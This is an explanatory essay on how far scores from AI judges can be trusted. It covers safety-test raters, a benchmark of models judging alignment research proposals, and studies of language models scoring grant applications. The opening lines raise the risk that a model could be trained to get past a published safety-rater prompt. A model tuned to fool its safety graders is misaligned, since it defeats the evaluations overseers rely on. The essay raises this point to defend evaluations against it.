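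If the rater's prompt for a safety test is published, a developer could train a model to write responses that get past a rater using that prompt. Using several prompts and keeping one private until the next edition would reduce this risk while still letting outsiders check most of the result.

Finding out which prompt or judge is right still takes expert labels, preferably for the responses on which the prompts disagree. In Zhang's data, many of those responses would involve copyright, and the experts might conclude that copyright needs a clearer definition or a separate table.

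### When a fine ranking is justified

A precise rank is justified when the gap in scores is large compared with all the errors that matter to the reader. DeepSeek ranked last among Zhang's six models for every prompt, and on each of Ayyagari's leaderboards the same model ranked first in all ten runs of each judge. A table that includes such a rank can also include a tie between the models in the middle.

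Small differences can also be real when the comparison is narrow. A developer who tests two versions of one model on the same requests, with the same judge and prompt, removes much of the variation that separates unrelated models' results. Suppose the new version gives harmful answers to 12 requests that the old version refused, and the reverse happens only twice. The harmful-response rate has risen by only 2.5 points, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 1 time in 80. The developer can then read those 14 pairs of responses to check the judge's verdicts.

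As with single scores, a program that has to choose one model can take the highest scorer even if its lead is within the noise. But a regulator or buyer needs a much larger gap, or a second test with new requests, to exclude the runner-up.

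## Ranking alignment research proposals by score

Proposals for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, are harder to score than harmful responses. For most requests, experts can say whether a reply would help someone do harm, but experienced researchers often disagree about which research ideas are good, and there are no results to check a score against because nobody has done the research yet. A harmful-response rate also averages hundreds of verdicts, so some of their errors cancel. A funder with 20 proposals needs a separate score for each, and errors in the other 19 don't cancel the error in any one score.

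In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well language models make such judgments, because people may need to automate part of safety work if AI development outpaces it. An automated researcher that picks poor projects would waste a lot of time.

### Building a test from expert opinions

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. It read 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellowship programme and worked out questions that could have prompted them. The team added some questions of its own and kept 45 in total. The model drafted 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of filtering left three per question. The resulting 135 proposals were each about 250 words long.

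Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience took part, and four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a typical language model's idea, a 3 meant something a research trainee might suggest over lunch, and a 5 meant an idea worthy of a full-time alignment researcher. The researchers could mark two proposals as roughly equal and were told to expect to do so regularly. They worked alone for about six minutes per proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs for about four more and revised their scores.

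Baig and colleagues then checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of a researcher from the other pair.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before the discussion, agreement was barely better than chance. Discussion helped only when the researcher felt strongly confident, and the 68% comes from about 60 comparisons. Averaging the two partners' pre-discussion scores gave 57%, so discussion may add something that averaging doesn't, but the samples are too small to be sure.

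The team also recorded the discussions and had a language model classify 129 disagreements. In 23% of them, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21%, they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. A more careful reading can fix the misreadings but not the first two kinds of disagreement.

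For the benchmark, the team kept only pairs in which a single researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. That left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. The team then limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. One researcher supplied the labels for 38 of the 92.

Other researchers agree with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The two proposals in a pair often had different raters, so this estimate is mostly based on comparing scores from two different people. It also excludes seven pairs that gave no clear preference. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. If the team had dropped surplus pairs at random instead of by a fixed rule, the 77% estimate could have been between 70% and 82%.

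### Nineteen models close to chance

In the main test, each of 19 models read both proposals in a pair and the researchers' rubric, then gave the probability that the researcher had preferred the first. The team averaged the probabilities over both orders of the proposals, and over prompts with and without the original question. Anthropic's Fable 5 matched the labels on 60% of pairs, Kimi K3 on 59% and Grok 4.5 on 58%. Claude Opus 5 reached 51%, GPT-5.6-sol 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in last place, 41%.

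The 95% intervals are about ±10 percentage points, so nearly all the models are statistically indistinguishable from chance. If 19 judges tossed coins independently on 92 pairs, we would expect the best to get about 60% right and the worst about 40%. The models ranged from 41% to 60%, with a mean of 52%. Their order in this table is therefore very weak evidence of which model has the best research judgment.

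Some evidence suggests that Fable 5's result is more than luck. Its agreement rose from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the most. When the prompt included the question, it agreed on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only 31% of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. In those 18 pairs, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the rubric had told raters to ignore this. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five models on these 18 pairs by 17 points. But this evidence all comes from the same 92 pairs, so it isn't independent confirmation.

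The order of the two proposals affected the probabilities some models gave. Swapping the proposals changed Qwen3.7-Max's probability by an average of 25 points, compared with 16 points when the question was repeated in the same order. For Fable 5, the average change was 4 points in both cases.

The comparison with people is slightly uneven because the researchers who set the labels had discussed each proposal with a colleague, and the models had no chance to. It shows only that single models did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals, on pairs where one of those researchers felt sure. The newest models tested date from July 2026, and later ones may do better.

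### What 58% agreement is worth

In a second test, the model saw one proposal at a time and gave it a score from 1 to 5 with two decimal places, which allows 401 values. The researchers chose from five values, and 72% of their scores were a 2 or a 3. Fable 5's scores matched the researcher's order in 46% of pairs with little reasoning and 58% with the most. Baig and colleagues don't report how often the models' scores tied or which numbers the models gave most often.

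A decimal score can make sense here, even though the model was predicting a whole number. A model that assigns a 75% probability to a 3 and 25% to a 2 could reasonably answer 2.75, which is the idea behind probability-weighted scores. Whether the .75 helps in choosing between proposals depends on how closely the model's scores follow the researcher's.

The calculations in the rest of this subsection are new and don't appear in the study. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, then for two proposals picked at random:

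agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

This gives 50% when r = 0 and 100% when r = 1. An agreement of 58% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25, but with the margin of ±10 points, the correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.54.

Suppose a funder picks the highest-scoring of 20 proposals, and the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.25 with proposal quality. The best of 20 proposals is typically 1.87 standard deviations above average, so a funder with a perfect judge would gain that much. With this judge, the funder would gain 0.25 × 1.87, or about 0.47 standard deviations.

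But the benchmark's pairs were far from random. The researchers' scores had a standard deviation of 0.94 points, so a gap of two points is at least 2.1 standard deviations, and such pairs should be easy. For a pair that the researcher scored D standard deviations apart, the same model gives:

agreement = Φ(r × D / √(2 × (1 − r²)))

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. With D = 2.1, an agreement of 58% requires a correlation of only 0.13, with a range from about zero to 0.30. Such a judge would agree with the researcher on about 54% of randomly chosen pairs, and its top-scored proposal out of 20 would be about 0.25 standard deviations above average, or a quarter of a point on the researchers' scale. The same formula gives a correlation of about 0.44 for the researchers' own 77% agreement.

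The next table shows how often the researcher would prefer the proposal with the higher model score, assuming the model's scores have a standard deviation of half a point.

| Gap between two model scores | Correlation 0.13 | Correlation 0.25 | Correlation 0.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.1% | 50.1% | 50.4% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 51% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 57% | 67% |
| 1 | 57% | 64% | 82% |

Even in the most optimistic column, the second decimal adds almost no information. It would take about a million independent pairs to distinguish an accuracy of 50.1% from chance. The first decimal adds little more, and gaps begin to matter only at half a point or more.

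### Evidence from grant applications

Ninety-two pairs are too few to estimate a weak correlation precisely, but research funders have far more data. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) scored 2,267 applications to two UK research councils, one for the social sciences and one for engineering and physical sciences. Confidentiality rules limited the study to six small or medium-sized open-weight models, which received only two sections of each application.

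The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored each application ten times with varied prompts. Its average scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average. Its correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, compared with 0.24 between one reviewer and another. So a modest model that had read part of the application agreed with a reviewer almost as well as a second reviewer did. Thelwall and colleagues calculate that, given two applications, the model would pick the one with the higher average reviewer score 57–61% of the time.

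Gemma's scores had the familiar problem of being too high and too close together. In one funding call, reviewers gave an average of 4.09 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.83, while Gemma's averages had a mean of 4.86 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Calibration can correct the mean and spread, but it leaves the ranking as weak as before.

Reviewers' scores are a shaky reference too. If 0.24 is taken as the reliability of one reviewer's score, the formula for distinguishable levels gives 1.1, which means that one score hardly separates applications at all. The reliability of a mean of k reviewers is:

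reliability = k × 0.24 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.24)

The average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.49. It would take 13 reviewers to reach 0.80, which is enough to distinguish three levels. Noise in the reviewers' average also makes the model look less skilled than it is. With three reviewers per application, an observed correlation of 0.26 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.26 / √0.49 = 0.37 with the average of a very large group of reviewers.

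*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) found a similar pattern in 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. The models' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores, and the highest was 0.33. The correlation between expert panels was 0.62, but only 26 applications had gone to two panels, and the interval around that estimate runs from 0.32 to 0.81.

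The models agreed more with each other (0.34) than with the experts, and they did about as well with only the title and summary as with the full text. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are guesses from patterns in the text and not evaluations in any meaningful sense. Such guesses can still correlate with quality, for instance because experts in a field tend to value certain topics, but they can't reflect the merit of a clever control experiment described only in the full text.

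### Sound and unsound research plans

A less demanding task is to judge whether a plan could work at all. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the hypothesis and planned experiments, but not the results, from 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR. It labelled each plan sound or unsound by the reviewers' soundness scores, leaving out papers with middling scores. Twelve models then judged the plans.

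With a standard prompt, the models approved 92% of the sound plans but also 74% of the unsound ones. With a stricter prompt to call a plan unsound unless it was clearly strong, they approved only 20% of the unsound plans but also only 36% of the sound ones.

The stricter prompt mostly made the models harsher and, on average, barely changed their ability to tell the two groups apart. Accuracy averaged across the two groups was 58.9% with the standard prompt and 58.2% with the strict one, where random guessing would give 50%. Some models changed more. Opus 4.6 improved from 63% to 69%, while GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 50% because it rejected every plan.

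The reviewers had seen the finished papers, so their labels might reflect results unavailable to the models. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans without seeing the results. With the standard prompt, the models still approved 65% of the plans that these researchers judged unsound. The models did detect gross errors. When the team inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound plans, GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77% to 1%.

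A rejection from a lenient judge is more informative than one from a strict judge. If half the plans are sound, about 76% of those the judge rejects under the standard, more lenient prompt are unsound, compared with 56% under the strict prompt. Approvals are more informative under the strict prompt, because 65% of approved plans are sound, compared with 55% under the standard prompt.

### Experts who change their minds

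Experts don't always give the same idea the same score, so their scores aren't a fixed standard for evaluating a judge. In one experiment, 63 scientists at a US university rated the same research idea twice, on a scale from 0 to 10. The reliability of their overall ratings was between 0.59 and 0.74, which is enough to distinguish only about two levels, even when the same person rates the same idea.

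The average rating also rose by 0.44 points. Depending on how the analysis treats outliers, the rise is between 0.31 and 0.48, and in some versions it could be due to chance. The scientists gave originality, clarity and other criteria about the same importance as before, so they may have applied the same standards more leniently.

A drift of this size can make a judge look better than it is. The experimenters tuned a language model to the first round of ratings and used it to select new ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but the unchanged idea gained 0.44, so drift alone could account for the improvement. A funder that tunes a judge to its reviewers can guard against this by mixing a few old proposals into each round as reference items, as it would for a judge.

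Different groups of experts can disagree even more. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues chose their two favourites from 40 proposals written by a language model and entered them in a real selection round for the fellowship, without saying who had written them. The selectors ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last.

### What a weak ranking can do

Whether a correlation of 0.13 or 0.25 is useful depends on the decision. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, ten of which its researchers would score highest if they read them all. The next table shows what happens to those ten under three uses of a judge's scores. It is again a new calculation that assumes bell curves.

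| Correlation with researchers | Best ten lost by discarding the bottom 20 | Best ten found by reading the top 30 | Best ten among the judge's top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random order) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.13 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.54 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 3.5 |

Letting the judge pick the winners is the worst of these uses, because even at 0.54 most of the best ten are not selected. Discarding the bottom 20 is safer, especially if people check the discards. Sandström and Thelwall describe how the Spanish foundation La Caixa does this. Two experts briefly check the applications that the model scores lowest, and the foundation rejects an application without full review only if both experts also consider it weak. This has saved few reviews, but the risk of rejecting a good application because of a model error is also small.

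Using scores to decide what people read first carries little risk if they eventually read everything, because a bad score only delays a proposal. If they have time for only 30 of 100 proposals, a correlation of 0.25 means they will read between four and five of the best ten on average, instead of the three expected from a random order.

The scores can also sort proposals into a few groups. With a correlation of 0.25, researchers would prefer a proposal from the top-scoring third to one from the bottom third about 65% of the time, and to one from the middle third about 58% of the time. A correlation this low therefore justifies about three groups at most, and even then proposals near a boundary may belong in the neighboring group.

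A narrower question might give a stronger signal than an overall score. Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, although the models' overall preferences were almost unrelated to novelty. The team found this by exploring 92 pairs after the fact, so it needs a test on new proposals before anyone uses novelty judgments to rank them.

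### Lotteries and shared ranks

Some funders already draw lots among applications that pass an initial quality check, to save reviewers' time and limit favouritism. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that model scores could sometimes replace the draw, because choosing by score beats choosing at random on average if the scores have any positive correlation with quality. The table above shows this advantage even at a correlation of 0.13.

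The gain shrinks when the proposals are already close, which is normally when a funder holds a lottery. Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.14 with those of funding panel members, who scored only shortlisted applications, and 0.19 with those of the initial reviewers. Sandström and Thelwall also propose using the scores to break ties, but this use has the least support for the same reason. If two proposals differ by a tenth of a point, following the score instead of tossing a coin improves the odds from 50% to perhaps 51%.

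A lottery also has advantages that the correlation doesn't measure. A proposal that loses one draw can win the next, but a judge that undervalues a proposal will probably reject it every time, along with others like it. Thelwall and colleagues raise the risk that applicants will learn to write for a judge, which a lottery avoids. Nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, so the harm from systematically favoring one kind of project could outweigh a 1-point gain in accuracy.

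A funder can combine the two methods. A judge removes the clearly weak proposals, with people checking its rejections. Researchers read the rest and fund any that they agree are outstanding, and a draw decides which others get the remaining grants. Because the draw ignores the judge's scores, it will fund some low-scoring proposals, and a few years later the funder can check whether the draw's high-scoring winners led to better research than its low-scoring ones.

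If the purpose is only to publish a list, shared ranks are enough. Three proposals with scores of 3.47, 3.42 and 3.38 can all be listed as "joint fourth", or alphabetically within a group, with rank intervals for readers who want more detail. Researchers in the benchmark's rating sessions could also mark two proposals as roughly equal. The models' scoring prompt included the same rubric but specified scores to two decimal places.
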